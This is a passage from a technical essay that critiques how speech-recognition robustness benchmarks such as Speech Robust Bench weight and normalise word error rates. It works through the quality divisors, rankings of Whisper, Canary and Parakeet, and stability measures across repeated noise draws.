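Hendrycks and Dietterich's mCE takes a ratio of sums within each kind of damage, then averages those ratios across kinds. The 2024 NWER averages ratios throughout. If "easy" and "hard" are faint and loud versions of the same noise, the mCE would rank Q above P under both baselines, while the 2024 NWER would rank P higher under one and Q higher under the other. Shah and colleagues borrowed the principle of the mCE but gave the baseline more influence on the result.

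The geometric mean also removes the baseline's influence on the ranking. It multiplies the ratios and takes a root instead of adding them, so the baseline divides every recognizer's score by the same number. P's geometric mean WER is √(5 × 50), or 15.8%, and Q's is 20%, so P ranks higher under any baseline. This method counts halving the WER equally in every condition, which is clear but debatable. It also fails if a recognizer makes no errors in some condition, because its score is then zero however badly it does elsewhere.

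If one recognizer has the lower WER in every condition, it scores better under any positive weights. The choice of baseline can therefore affect which recognizer ranks higher only when each does better in some conditions. The 2024 results include such a case. OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 had the best overall score, but a version of HuBERT, a recognizer from Meta, did better on six perturbations.

### Dividing by speech quality

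The 2025 conference paper stops using DeepSpeech and estimates difficulty from the audio. Shah and colleagues use two programs, DNSMOS and PESQ, to predict a mean opinion score, the average quality rating a panel of listeners would give a recording. DNSMOS is a neural network that scores a recording without the undamaged original, whereas PESQ uses signal processing to compare the two.

The calculation has four steps:

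1. Run both programs on the clean and perturbed recordings.
2. Multiply each score by −1, so that worse sound gets a higher number.
3. Rescale the numbers from each program so that they have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25.
4. Combine the two into one divisor for each condition.

For one program, steps 2 and 3 amount to this formula:

Rescaled score = 50 + 25 × (mean quality − quality of this recording) / standard deviation of quality

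The 2025 NWER is WER divided by the divisor, and NWERD is WERD divided by the same number. The published NWERD values are this quotient multiplied by 100. For example, NVIDIA's Canary had a WERD of 205 points on accented Spanish, where the divisor is 29.3. The quotient is about 7.0, and Shah and colleagues report an NWERD of 700.

The advantage of a quality divisor over a baseline recognizer is that it doesn't inherit DeepSpeech's particular weaknesses or depend on how a scorer treats numbers and spelling. Shah and colleagues report plain WERD for deliberate attacks, because the tester computes harmful noise separately for each recognizer. The audio, and therefore the divisor, would differ between recognizers.

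Some of the conference paper's values show how the divisor behaves:

| Condition | DNSMOS, rescaled | PESQ, rescaled | Divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 23.1 | – | 23.1 |
| Treble boost, mildest | 20.8 | 2.1 | 12.4 |
| Accented English | 33.1 | – | 33.1 |
| Slowed speech, mildest | 18.9 | 85.9 | 51.4 |
| Echo, mildest | 40.6 | 71.3 | 54.9 |
| Echo, strongest | 36.5 | 67.9 | 51.4 |
| White noise, 10 dB | 103.8 | 83.0 | 91.7 |
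| White noise, 0 dB | 119.6 | 66.0 | 82.7 |
| Dinner party, distant microphone | 102.2 | – | 102.2 |

When a condition has both a PESQ and a DNSMOS score, the divisor is usually close to their average. The recordings of accents and dinner parties have no PESQ score, because there is no undamaged original to compare them with, so their weights come from DNSMOS alone.

### An arbitrary zero

Shah and colleagues describe the divisor as a measure of lost quality, but clean speech, which has lost none, has a divisor of 23.1. The formula measures how far a recording is from the average recording in the benchmark and then adds 50, a number with no basis in speech or listening. The scale's zero is therefore a convention, as it is in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Ratios on such a scale mean little, and this includes weights made by dividing by the score.

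The size of the effect is easy to work out. A revised version of the preprint, which uses the same method, gives a divisor of 11.6 for the mildest treble boost and 100.9 for white noise at 0 dB. A point of WERD therefore counts 8.7 times as much under the treble boost. If Shah and colleagues had set the mean at 100 and left everything else alone, the divisors would be 61.6 and 150.9, and the factor would be about 2.4. Applying these divisors to P and Q, with the treble boost as the easy condition and the noise as the hard one, gives:

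| Mean of the scale | Divisors (easy, hard) | P's score | Q's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.6, 100.9 | 46.3 | 62.9 | P |
| 100 | 61.6, 150.9 | 20.6 | 21.4 | P |
| 150 | 111.6, 200.9 | 14.7 | 14.4 | Q |

P ranks well ahead of Q when the constant is 50 and barely ahead when it is 100, but Q ranks ahead when it is above about 128. The designers could have set the constant at any round number, and their choice can change the ranking just as the choice of baseline recognizer can.

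Setting the zero at clean speech, the obvious choice, makes the problem worse. On the DNSMOS scale, accented English would have a divisor of 10.0 and the distant dinner party 79.1, a ratio of 7.9 instead of the published 3.1. The mildest treble boost would have a negative divisor, because DNSMOS rates the boosted speech slightly above the original. Any scale with a meaningful zero has the same problem as error ratios with low clean WERs, because mild conditions lie close to zero and dividing by such small values gives them enormous weights. Moving the zero further from the mild conditions avoids this but makes the weights arbitrary.

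Even the published scale only narrowly avoids dividing by zero or a negative number. A recording two standard deviations better than average gets a rescaled score of exactly zero, and a better one gets a negative score. The mildest treble boost has a rescaled PESQ score of 2.1, so if PESQ alone were the divisor, an error there would count about 40 times as much as an error in white noise at 10 dB.

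The formula uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole collection, so changing the collection changes every weight. This seems to have happened between the revised preprint and the conference paper. The DNSMOS score for the mildest bass boost moved from 22.5 to 23.9, and the one for white noise at 0 dB from 117.3 to 119.6. The other DNSMOS scores also shifted, in a pattern consistent with the quality ratings staying the same and only their mean and standard deviation changing. These shifts are small, but they could be larger when users add their own datasets, as they are invited to do.

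### What DNSMOS and PESQ can judge

A good measure of difficulty should at least rise as a perturbation gets stronger. The divisor does this for most perturbations, but for echo it falls steadily, from 54.9 at a delay of 125 milliseconds to 51.4 at one second. An error under the strongest echo therefore counts slightly more than an error under the mildest. The severity grades may be wrong, if a long delay sounds no worse than a short one, or the two programs may measure the difficulty of echo inaccurately.

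White noise at 0 dB also has a lower divisor than white noise at 10 dB, even though the noise is ten times as powerful. DNSMOS changes in the expected direction, but PESQ's rescaled score, which should rise with more noise, falls from 83.0 to 66.0. In the revised preprint, it rose from 82.8 to 86.1. More noise is unlikely to have improved the sound, so the conference figure of 66.0 may well be a mistake. That figure makes errors at 0 dB count 22% more than they would with the preprint's divisor.

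DNSMOS and PESQ scores differ most for changes of speed. Playing speech at seven-eighths of its normal rate gives a DNSMOS score of 18.9, better than clean speech, but a PESQ score of 85.9, close to the worst for any perturbation. Mild changes of tempo and pitch also get PESQ scores between 79 and 86. On PESQ, slightly slow speech scores about as badly as speech mixed with an equal amount of background noise.

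The likely reason is that PESQ, which Rix and colleagues introduced in 2001, was designed to assess telephone networks and codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission. A telephone line may add hiss or drop fragments of a word, but it should deliver speech at its original speed and pitch. PESQ compares the two recordings piece by piece, so stretching the speech or shifting its pitch creates a mismatch nearly everywhere, even if a listener would hardly mind. Averaging PESQ with DNSMOS gives mildly slowed speech a divisor of 51.4, the same as faint everyday noise at 30 dB. With DNSMOS alone, errors on slowed speech would count 2.7 times as much.

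There is independent evidence that programs of this kind work reasonably well for background noise. Ravizza (2025), in *Towards Robust Speech Quality Evaluation in Challenging Acoustic Conditions*, compared four of them, including a version of DNSMOS, with the ratings of 32 listeners. Correlations for overall quality often exceeded 0.9, but the programs were less consistent at ranking systems, particularly in complex conditions. The study did not test PESQ or the effects of altered speed or pitch. It is better evidence for using DNSMOS to tell a quiet room from a loud one than for the exact ratio between two divisors.

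Even a perfect prediction of listeners' ratings wouldn't fully capture difficulty for a recognizer, because speech can sound clean and still be hard to recognize. Shah and colleagues kept only accented recordings with a DNSMOS score of at least 3.4. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of accent from that of poor sound quality, but it also guaranteed a low divisor. The published scores imply that DeepSpeech's WER on accented English was about 45%, three times its WER on clean audiobooks. With DeepSpeech as the baseline, a point of WER on accented speech would therefore count a third as much as a point on clean speech, whereas with the quality divisor it counts 70% as much.

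Difficulty also varies between recognizers. If the divisor measured difficulty well for all of them, each recognizer would have similar NWERDs across categories of perturbation. The base version of Whisper, however, has an average NWERD of 8.7 for everyday noise and 88.8 for audio processing, which covers filters, resampling and extreme volume. A category with an unusually large value can then dominate the average. Canary's average NWERD in Spanish is 120.3, but it would be 23.7 without accented speech. Most of the difference comes from the WERD of 205 points for accented speech, which would distort a plain average too, but the low divisor for accents increases the distortion.

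### Should hard conditions count for less?

Dividing by difficulty gives more weight to errors in easy conditions, as Shah and colleagues intend. This is reasonable because a recognizer that makes errors in a slight hiss has a more basic fault than one that fails beside a jet engine. Also, when noise has destroyed most of the speech, differences in WER may depend mainly on how each recognizer fails. One that outputs nothing scores 100%, and one that invents sentences can score far more, though both transcripts are useless. Without weights, these differences could outweigh any differences in moderate noise.

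Mild disturbances are probably also more common in everyday use, but that is a reason to weight conditions by frequency rather than difficulty. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions at their approximate real-world frequency. Under that definition, a condition's weight depends on how often it arises, however severe it is. Weighting by difficulty gives similar results only where hard conditions are rare. A developer of software for emergency calls might care most about the conditions that NWERD discounts.

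A recent study of language models makes the opposite choice. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, took 100 grade-school maths problems and altered them in seven ways, such as rewording them, adding spelling mistakes or inserting irrelevant sentences. This produced 4,473 test questions, which she put to four models. Her stability score gives more weight to larger alterations:

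Stability = sum of (correctness × size of the change) / sum of (size of the change)

Correctness is usually 1 or 0, and the size of the change is the share of the text's characters that differ from the original. A correct answer to a question with 40% of its characters changed counts four times as much as a correct answer to one with 10% changed.

The same idea can be applied to P and Q by treating 100 minus WER as accuracy. With weights of 20 for the easy condition and 80 for the hard one, P's stability is (20 × 95 + 80 × 50) / 100, or 59%, and Q's is 66%. Q therefore ranks first on stability, whereas dividing WER by the same 20 and 80 ranks P first. The rankings differ because stability gives most weight to success under heavy disturbance, as a sign of robustness, while normalised WER gives most weight to errors under light disturbance, as a sign of fragility.

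Multiplying by the weights is safer than dividing by them. A question with almost no change adds almost nothing to Golsefid's score, whereas a condition with a divisor near zero would dominate NWERD. However, the amount of changed text, which sets her weights, is a crude guide to difficulty. Conflicting instructions can be a short addition to a problem, yet performance collapsed on them in all four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which performed well with irrelevant and padded text.

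Golsefid also reports two results that avoid weighting across severities: accuracy at each level, and a collapse point, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. The speech equivalent is the mildest severity at which accuracy retention drops below 80%. NVIDIA's Parakeet would reach that point on meetings at −5 dB, where it retained 71.4% of its accuracy, but not on audiobooks, where it retained 89.7%. The 80% threshold is also a convention, but it is easy to understand, and moving it changes the collapse point without changing how much one kind of noise counts relative to another.

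## Controlled experiments: one perturbed copy of each recording

The simplest controlled experiment makes one perturbed copy of each clean recording at each severity and compares the WER on the perturbed copies with the WER on the clean recordings. Shah and colleagues ran it on more than twenty recognizers, and their results show how much a ranking depends on the choice of average.

### How Speech Robust Bench works

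Shah and colleagues began with 69 perturbations in the March 2024 preprint and expanded the test to 114 scenarios for the 2025 conference paper. In the later version they perturb three sets of clean speech: 5.4 hours of English audiobooks from LibriSpeech, 3.8 hours of TED talks and 10 hours of Spanish audiobooks. The perturbations fall into six categories:

| Category | Perturbations | Example of the range |
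|---|---|---|
| Everyday noise | 6 (four noise collections, music, other voices) | SNR from 30 to 0 dB |
| White noise | 1 | SNR from 30 to 0 dB |
| Room acoustics | 3 (echo, simulated rooms, real rooms) | Simulated reverberation lasting 0.27 to 1.33 seconds |
| Special effects | 11 (including speed, pitch, bass and chorus) | Pitch shifted by a quarter of an octave to a full octave |
| Audio processing | 4 (resampling, amplification, two filters) | Volume multiplied by 10 to 40 |
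| Deliberate attacks | 2 | SNR from 40 to 10 dB |

The total of 114 appears to come from these 27 perturbations at four severities each (108), plus six kinds of recording without severity grades. Those six are accented speech, computer-generated speech, and near- and distant-microphone recordings of both meetings and dinner parties.

Shah and colleagues describe everyday noise at 40 to 10 dB in the main text but list it at 30 to 0 dB in their table of settings, so anyone repeating the test should check the noise levels.

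The benchmark's software picks a random room for each utterance, just as it picks a random noise recording. One draw per utterance is enough to estimate an average over a test set, but it can't show how much a different draw would have changed any one transcript.

### The English ranking

The strongest recognizers in the 2025 results date from 2022 to 2024. Shah and colleagues left small and less accurate ones out of their main English table, which has nine entries:

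| Recognizer | Clean WER | Average NWERD | Average without meetings and dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 13.0 | 5.9 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1b | 5.9% | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 15.4 | 8.7 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1b | 6.0% | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Canary-1b | 6.0% | 17.5 | 10.7 |
| wav2vec2-large, self-trained | 7.7% | 33.5 | 23.5 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 33.5 | 22.9 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 33.6 | 27.2 |
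| wav2vec2-large | 9.7% | 42.4 | 32.0 |

Canary was first on the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time and Whisper large-v2 was tenth, but here Whisper is first and Canary fifth. The published average gives equal weight to nine categories, so white noise, a single perturbation, counts as much as all eleven special effects together. The two categories for meetings and dinner parties make up 65% of Whisper large-v2's total, although they contain no perturbed copies. The top five recognizers and their order stay the same when these two categories are left out, as in the last column.

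It could still depend on subtracting the clean WER, which is two points lower for Canary. This can be checked against the paper's results for each dataset, which Shah and colleagues label NWERD but which are evidently plain WERDs. For accented English, Whisper large-v2 has a value of 3.7. Dividing that by 33.1, the quality divisor for accents, and multiplying by 100 gives 11.2, which is its NWERD in the main table.

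Adding a recognizer's WERD to its clean WER on the same dataset gives its WER on the perturbed speech. For LibriSpeech the sums are:

| LibriSpeech condition | Parakeet RNN-T 1.1b | Whisper large-v2 | Canary-1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.6% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Everyday noise | 4.2% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| White noise | 3.4% | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| Computer-generated speech | 4.6% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Special effects | 5.3% | 5.5% | 14.4% |
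| Room acoustics | 9.6% | 6.9% | 11.0% |
| Audio processing | 6.7% | 10.8% | 14.0% |
| Average of the six perturbed categories | 5.6% | 7.4% | 9.1% |

Canary's average is worse than Whisper's even without subtraction, and the same is true on TED talks (17.7% against 16.1%), so Shah and colleagues' finding about Canary still holds. Whisper's first place is less certain, because Parakeet made fewer errors than Whisper in every LibriSpeech category except room acoustics.

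In the table, Canary had a lower WER than Whisper in both everyday noise and white noise, including on TED talks (13.3% against 14.6% in everyday noise, and 13.1% against 14.7% in white noise). Some of Whisper's extra errors may be formatting mismatches, but nothing in the table suggests that Canary handles background noise badly. Whisper did better with special effects, room acoustics and audio processing.

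Shah and colleagues suggest that Whisper's training data may have included music, film soundtracks and speech from many kinds of room. This is a plausible reason for the gap, but the experiment can't confirm it because the models differ in other ways too. Whisper large-v2 has 1.55 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, while Canary has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 85,000 hours.

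When the dataset results are read as WERDs, the self-trained wav2vec2 model has an average WER of 14.4% on perturbed LibriSpeech and mms-1b has 25.5%, so wav2vec2 gave much better transcripts despite its larger WERD. On TED talks the figures are 30.5% and 39.6%. The same reading puts DeepSpeech's WER on accented English at 108.5%, instead of the roughly 45% implied by the NWERD heading. With DeepSpeech as the baseline, a point of WER on accented speech would count only about a seventh as much as a point on clean speech.

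### What an average can hide

Whisper base and the self-trained wav2vec2 model are practically tied in the English ranking, at 33.6 and 33.5. Whisper base had the lower NWERD in seven of the nine categories, but its much higher score in audio processing, 88.8 against 30.7, cancels that advantage. A developer who never resamples or filters audio would therefore have more reason to choose Whisper base than one who works with old telephone recordings.

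The WERD gap between Whisper medium and large-v2 on LibriSpeech also comes mostly from one category, audio processing. Both models have a clean WER of 3.9%, so their WERDs are directly comparable. The average WERD is 6.0 points for medium and 3.5 for large-v2, and audio processing accounts for 2.0 points of that 2.5-point difference. Medium did slightly better than large-v2 in white noise.

Spanish has the most extreme case. Shah and colleagues tested six recognizers in their main Spanish table, with seven categories and no meetings or dinner parties:

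| Recognizer | Clean WER | NWERD, accents | Average of all seven | Average without accents | Median of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 5.8% | 6.8 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 9.2 |
| mms-1b | 15.7% | 26.3 | 33.8 | 35.1 | 32.7 |
| wav2vec2-large | 6.8% | 31.6 | 49.7 | 52.7 | 31.8 |
| Whisper base | 14.8% | 62.0 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 60.4 |
| wav2vec2-base | 25.7% | 45.6 | 69.4 | 73.4 | 55.9 |
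| Canary-1b | 3.2% | 699.9 | 120.3 | 23.7 | 28.6 |

Canary has the best clean WER but the worst published average, because its WERD on accented speech is 205 points. It would rank second if that figure were below about 28 points, or if accented speech were excluded. It also ranks second by the median, which includes all seven categories but limits the influence of any one.

Canary's WERD was only 4.6 points on accented English, but its WERD of 205 points on accented Spanish means a WER of about 208%. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed 100%, so Canary must have inserted at least 108 extra words for every hundred spoken. Ordinary mishearing is unlikely to explain this. A recognizer that gets stuck repeating a phrase could raise the average this much on very few recordings. If two in a hundred produced transcripts a hundred times too long, they would add roughly 200 points. The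 average could therefore be high because Canary fails on most accented Spanish or because it fails severely on a few clips. The distribution of WER across utterances would show which.

At least one other figure in the Spanish results looks wrong. In white noise, the WERD and NWERD of five recognizers differ by less than 8%, but mms-1b has a WERD of 37.1 and an NWERD of 9.3. An NWERD near 35 would fit the pattern better and would raise the recognizer's average to about 37.5, which would still rank second.

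Shah and colleagues found that wav2vec2-large was the most robust Spanish recognizer under the 2024 NWER, but Whisper large-v2 leads under the 2025 NWERD. The formula and the scenarios both changed between the two editions, so the new formula alone may not explain the different result. In the 2025 results, Whisper beats wav2vec2-large on clean Spanish and in all seven perturbed categories, so no set of positive weights on those categories could rank wav2vec2-large above Whisper. Something other than the weighting, such as the test audio or the way the team ran the recognizers, probably changed too.

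In the other languages, Whisper's lead over Canary is smaller. The average WER on perturbed audiobooks was 13.9% for Whisper and 14.3% for Canary in German, and 15.4% and 16.2% in French. Canary had the lower clean WER in both languages. Ranking by WERD makes Whisper look clearly better for German and French users, although the two recognizers make nearly the same number of errors on perturbed speech.

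### Size, training data and architecture

Shah and colleagues found that larger recognizers tended to be more robust and that the amount of training data made little difference. The Whisper family provides the best evidence on size, because each of its five multilingual versions is listed with the same 680,000 hours of training audio. Their average WERD on LibriSpeech falls from 26.2 points for tiny to 19.8 for base, 9.2 for small, 6.0 for medium and 3.5 for large-v2. HuBERT is an exception, since its XL version is three times the size of its large version but has a higher WERD, at 13.2 points against 10.6.

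The finding about training data is weaker, because hours of audio are a poor measure of what a recognizer learned from them. Parakeet and the self-trained wav2vec2 model were trained on similar amounts of audio, 64,000 and 60,000 hours, but on LibriSpeech the larger Parakeet RNN-T has an average WERD of 4.0 points and wav2vec2 has 12.6. Most of wav2vec2's hours are pre-training, in which a network learns from speech without transcripts. A plot of robustness against hours counts them the same as hours of training on transcribed speech.

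Shah and colleagues also compared architectures. CTC models predict the text at each moment largely independently, while RNN-T models also take into account the text they have already produced. RNN-T models did better under ordinary perturbations. Parakeet allows a fair comparison because it comes in both types with the same size and the same hours of data. The RNN-T version had the smaller WERD at both sizes, 4.0 points against 5.4 and 6.1 against 6.7. The comparison with sequence-to-sequence models, such as Whisper, is less clear. Of two SpeechBrain recognizers with the same kind of encoder, the RNN-T version had a larger WERD than the sequence-to-sequence version, 13.5 points against 12.2.

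### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can search for the faint noise that most degrades a particular recognizer's output. In one version of the test, Shah and colleagues compute separate noise for each utterance, using full knowledge of the recognizer's internals. In the other, they look for a single noise that degrades the output for many utterances, which is closer to something an attacker could play in a room.

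The ranking changes completely when each utterance has its own noise. Wav2vec2-large then has the smallest WERD in the main English table, at 31.1 points, compared with 53.6 for Whisper large-v2 and 61.7 for Canary. With a single shared noise, the order reverses again, with 2.7 points for Whisper base, 6.2 for Whisper large-v2 and 16.6 for wav2vec2-large. Averaging the two attacks makes wav2vec2-large look the most robust, although it is among the worst against shared noise, the more realistic attack.

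These numbers are also harder to interpret than results for ordinary noise, because a small WERD may mean either that the recognizer resists attack or that the search failed to find an effective perturbation.

Shah and colleagues report that the attacks raised Whisper's WER on LibriSpeech more for women than for men. They compare the sexes under each kind of perturbation by taking the logarithm of women's WER divided by men's. By this measure, recognition is on average more accurate for men on English and Spanish audiobooks, and for women on TED talks, meetings and crowdsourced recordings. The measure doesn't subtract the gap between the sexes on clean recordings, so it mixes clean accuracy with robustness, much as plain noisy WER does. The TED set also has 16 speakers, so a few voices that are hard to recognise could determine which sex the result favours.

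### Newer versions of Whisper in noise

*ASR Under Noise* includes two successors to Whisper large-v2: large-v3, and a faster version called turbo that cuts the part of the network that writes the text from 32 layers to 4. The team trained both further on Javanese and Sundanese, with or without added noise, and tested them on eight kinds of background sound that were absent from training. For Sundanese the WERs were:

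| Recognizer and training speech | Clean | High SNR | Low SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v3, clean | 3.7% | 6.6% | 79.9% |
| Large-v3, noisy | 4.1% | 5.9% | 41.4% |
| Turbo, clean | 4.8% | 9.8% | 160.4% |
| Turbo, noisy | 6.2% | 8.6% | 65.4% |

After clean training, turbo was worse than large-v3 by about one point without noise, three points in mild noise and 80 points in loud noise. The gap on clean speech was therefore a poor predictor of the gap in loud noise.

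Training with noise halved large-v3's WER at low SNR in Sundanese. In Javanese, it raised WER from 100.8% to 115.0% for large-v3 and from 134.2% to 153.7% for turbo. All four sets of transcripts were useless on average, so the differences mostly reflect how many extra words each model produced. At high SNR, noise training helped large-v3 in both languages. In an average over all noise levels, the extra words would have outweighed that benefit.

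These numbers cannot be compared directly with the 2025 ranking because the languages, noises and training differ. The same applies to NVIDIA's figures for parakeet-tdt-0.6b-v2. A fair test of whether newer recognizers are more robust than large-v2 would require running all the models on the same perturbed files, most of which Shah and colleagues have published.

### Reverberation and a suspicious word error rate

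In *Whisper-RIR-Mega*, Goswami (2026) studied a single perturbation, room reverberation. A room impulse response describes how a room reflects a short, sharp sound, and combining it with a clean recording gives the speech as it would sound in that room. Goswami paired 2,000 LibriSpeech utterances with one response each, added no noise, and set aside 1,600 pairs for testing. Goswami calls the responses real measurements in this paper, but described the collection as simulated in the title of an earlier paper about it.

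The results include character error rate (CER), which counts wrong letters in the way that WER counts wrong words:

| Whisper version | Clean WER | Reverberant WER | Difference | Clean CER | Reverberant CER | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 54.88% | 70.38% | 15.50 | 3.72% | 7.52% | 3.80 |
| Base | 46.50% | 57.94% | 11.44 | 3.08% | 4.88% | 1.80 |
| Small | 35.88% | 43.31% | 7.44 | 2.05% | 3.04% | 0.99 |
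| Medium | 30.06% | 36.00% | 5.94 | 1.90% | 2.38% | 0.48 |
| Large-v3 | 29.00% | 31.31% | 2.31 | 3.07% | 4.51% | 1.44 |

Reverberation harmed large-v3 least when measured by WER, but when measured by CER it harmed medium least and large-v3 came third. Goswami concludes that larger models are steadily less sensitive to reverberation, which is true only of the WER column.

The WERs are hard to believe. A clean WER of 29% to 55% is far too high for audiobooks and doesn't fit a CER of 2% to 4%. Whisper small has a clean WER of 35.88% here, but Shah and colleagues report 4.3% for it on clean LibriSpeech, and Goswami's companion collection, *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), gives 5.20%.

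All ten WERs are multiples of 1/1600, after rounding. For example, 54.88% is 878/1600 and 31.31% is 501/1600. A percentage with two decimals has a 16% chance of matching such a fraction, so all ten would match by chance about once in 90 million times. The CERs show no such pattern. The most likely explanation is that the "WER" is really the share of the 1,600 utterances with at least one error. This could happen if the scoring program failed to split the text into words and treated each utterance as one long word. A twenty-word sentence with one mistake would then score 100% instead of 5%. The paper doesn't describe such a measure, so this is an inference from the arithmetic.

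It would also explain why the two error rates disagree about large-v3. Reverberation raised the number of large-v3 transcripts containing an error by only 37, from 464 to 501, compared with a rise of 95 for medium. But if the explanation is right, large-v3's mistakes were larger. Its average faulty transcript had about 11% of its characters wrong on clean speech and 14% in reverberation, against 6% and 7% for medium. A few very bad outputs could account for this difference. About 19 completely wrong transcripts among the 1,600 would raise clean CER from medium's level to large-v3's, and fewer would be enough if some were too long.

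An earlier abstract gave reverberation penalties of 0.12 to 1.07 points, but the current paper gives 2.31 to 15.50 and doesn't explain the change. A change of units can't explain it, because the smallest penalty grew by a factor of 19 and the largest by a factor of 14. The earlier range doesn't match the CER penalties either. Until Goswami publishes word-level scores, the CERs are safer to rely on than the rest of the table.

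*RIR-Mega-Speech* gives a better estimate of the effect on Whisper small's WER, which rose from 5.20% to 7.70% on 1,500 pairs of clean and reverberant utterances. The interval for the 2.50-point difference runs from 2.06 to 2.98. Because the utterances are paired, it is about half as wide as it would be if the clean and reverberant errors were independent. The ratio of reverberant to clean WER is 1.48, the same as the ratio of the model's two CERs in Goswami's other test and well above the 1.21 calculated from the doubtful WERs.

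### From harm to expected errors

Controlled tests like these are useful for finding which disturbance causes errors. They don't measure how often that disturbance occurs in practice, and that frequency can change which recognizer is better. On LibriSpeech, Canary's WER was 4.7% in everyday noise and 11.0% under room acoustics, while Whisper large-v2's was 5.9% and 6.9%. If a user's recordings had only these two problems, one at a time and at the benchmark's severities, Canary would make fewer errors as long as room acoustics affected less than about 23% of the speech. Above that share, Whisper would be better. The benchmark's average instead gives equal weight to both categories and to special effects such as double-speed speech, which doesn't occur in a meeting room.

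Real disturbances also occur together. A distant microphone in a kitchen picks up reverberation, a running tap and a second speaker at once, and their combined harm may be more than the sum of their separate effects. Perturbing clean recordings in one way at a time leaves out these combinations. *ASR Under Noise* acknowledges a similar gap in its tests, whose artificial noise can't fully reproduce overlapping conversation or the variety of recording devices.

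## Controlled experiments: repeated draws of noise

If a tester adds new noise of the same kind and level to the same recording, the recognizer may produce a different transcript. A test with one noisy copy of each recording can't measure this variation, which matters to anyone who gives the same voice command in the same kitchen every day. The March 2024 preprint of *Speech Robust Bench* therefore included a separate test of output stability, which Shah and colleagues adapted from image recognition.

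### The flip rate in image recognition

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second set of images, ImageNet-P, to test whether a program keeps giving the same answer when a photograph changes very slightly. They used ten kinds of change to turn each photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames. In most sequences, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before, for example with the picture moved one pixel to the left. In the noise sequences, the first frame is the clean photograph and each later frame is the same photograph with new faint noise added.

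The flip probability is the share of comparisons in which the program's answer changes:

Flip probability = comparisons with a changed answer / all comparisons

Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the previous one when the change is gradual, but with the clean photograph when the change is noise, because noise frames have no natural order. A sequence of 31 frames gives 30 comparisons, so three changed answers mean a flip probability of 10%. They divide this by AlexNet's flip probability for the same kind of change to get the flip rate, then average over the ten kinds to get the mean flip rate.

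The flip probability is calculated without the correct answer, so a program that gives every photograph the same label has a flip probability of zero. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the flip rate to accompany their error scores and observed that the two kinds of robustness "track distinct concepts".

Shah and colleagues rejected the flip rate for speech because it works only when the output is a single label. If a transcript counted as flipped whenever any word changed, the flip rate would depend heavily on length. With an independent 2% chance of each word changing, a three-word command would flip 6% of the time and a twenty-word sentence 33%. A single changed article would also count as much as a completely different sentence.

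### WER variance

Their replacement is WER variance (WERV), the variance of WER over repeated random draws of noise. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a kind of noise and an SNR.
2. For each utterance, draw K samples of the noise and add each one to the clean recording.
3. Collect the first noisy copy of every utterance into one test set, the second copies into another, and so on, to make K complete test sets.
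4. Transcribe each set and compute its WER.
5. Calculate the variance of the K WERs.

Suppose K is 5 and the WERs are 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%. The variance is 2.5 squared percentage points, and the standard deviation is about 1.6 points.

These steps follow the written description, but the formula is ambiguous. It takes the variance of the WER between a whole noisy test set and rᵢ, which Shah and colleagues define as the reference transcript of one utterance. This could mean pooling all the utterances before taking the variance, as in the steps above, or taking a separate variance for each utterance and averaging the results.

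The two readings give very different numbers. Pooling averages over many utterances, and their random ups and downs largely cancel. For N independent utterances of equal length, the standard deviation of the pooled WER is the standard deviation for one utterance divided by √N. For LibriSpeech's 2,620 utterances, that gives:

| | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One utterance | 10 points | 100 |
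| Pooled WER of 2,620 utterances | 0.2 points | 0.04 |

A recognizer could thus transcribe the same sentence quite differently from one draw to the next and still have a nearly constant pooled WER. The pooled variance also depends on the size of the test set. On the later benchmark's 1,155 TED talk utterances, the same 10-point spread would give a variance 2.3 times as large, although the recognizer would be no less stable.

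Averaging separate variances avoids this problem but gives short utterances too much influence. If noise makes a recognizer miss one particular word half the time, the standard deviation is 25 points for a two-word command and 2.5 points for a twenty-word sentence, so the command's variance is a hundred times as large. A reported WERV is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states how it was calculated.

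The cancellation also requires a separate noise sample for each utterance, as in Shah and colleagues' procedure. If a tester instead added the same café recording to every utterance in a copy, errors on different utterances would tend to rise and fall together. Even a correlation of 0.01 between utterances would raise the pooled standard deviation in the table from 0.2 to 1.0 points.

### Thirty draws of two kinds of noise

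Shah and colleagues made 30 copies of each LibriSpeech utterance with Gaussian noise, the usual form of white noise, and 30 with recordings of everyday noise. All the copies had an SNR of 10 dB, the mildest of that edition's four levels, which went down to −10 dB. The results therefore don't cover louder noise, where transcription is most likely to fail.

Whisper large-v2 was the most stable recognizer on average, followed by HuBERT-large. The English-only version of Whisper tiny had the second-lowest WERV in everyday noise and the second-highest in Gaussian noise. Whisper large-v2 was also much less stable in Gaussian noise than in everyday noise, while HuBERT-large had a low WERV in both.

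Shah and colleagues write that recognizers were "generally more stable" in everyday noise, but their summary lists three that were more stable and three that were less stable. It omits Whisper tiny, whose change of rank implies that it was also more stable in everyday noise, which makes the count only four to three.

One might expect WERV to be larger in everyday noise than in Gaussian noise for every recognizer, because everyday recordings may differ in kind, such as a steady fan and a barking dog. Draws of Gaussian noise differ only in their random values and sound identical to a listener. Suppose half the draws of everyday noise are of a fan and half are of a dog, and a recognizer always has a WER of 5% on a sentence with the fan and 25% with the dog. The variance is 100, even though the WER never changes within either kind of noise. WERV in everyday noise therefore reflects sensitivity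 to both the kind of noise and its random detail, while WERV in Gaussian noise reflects only sensitivity to random detail.

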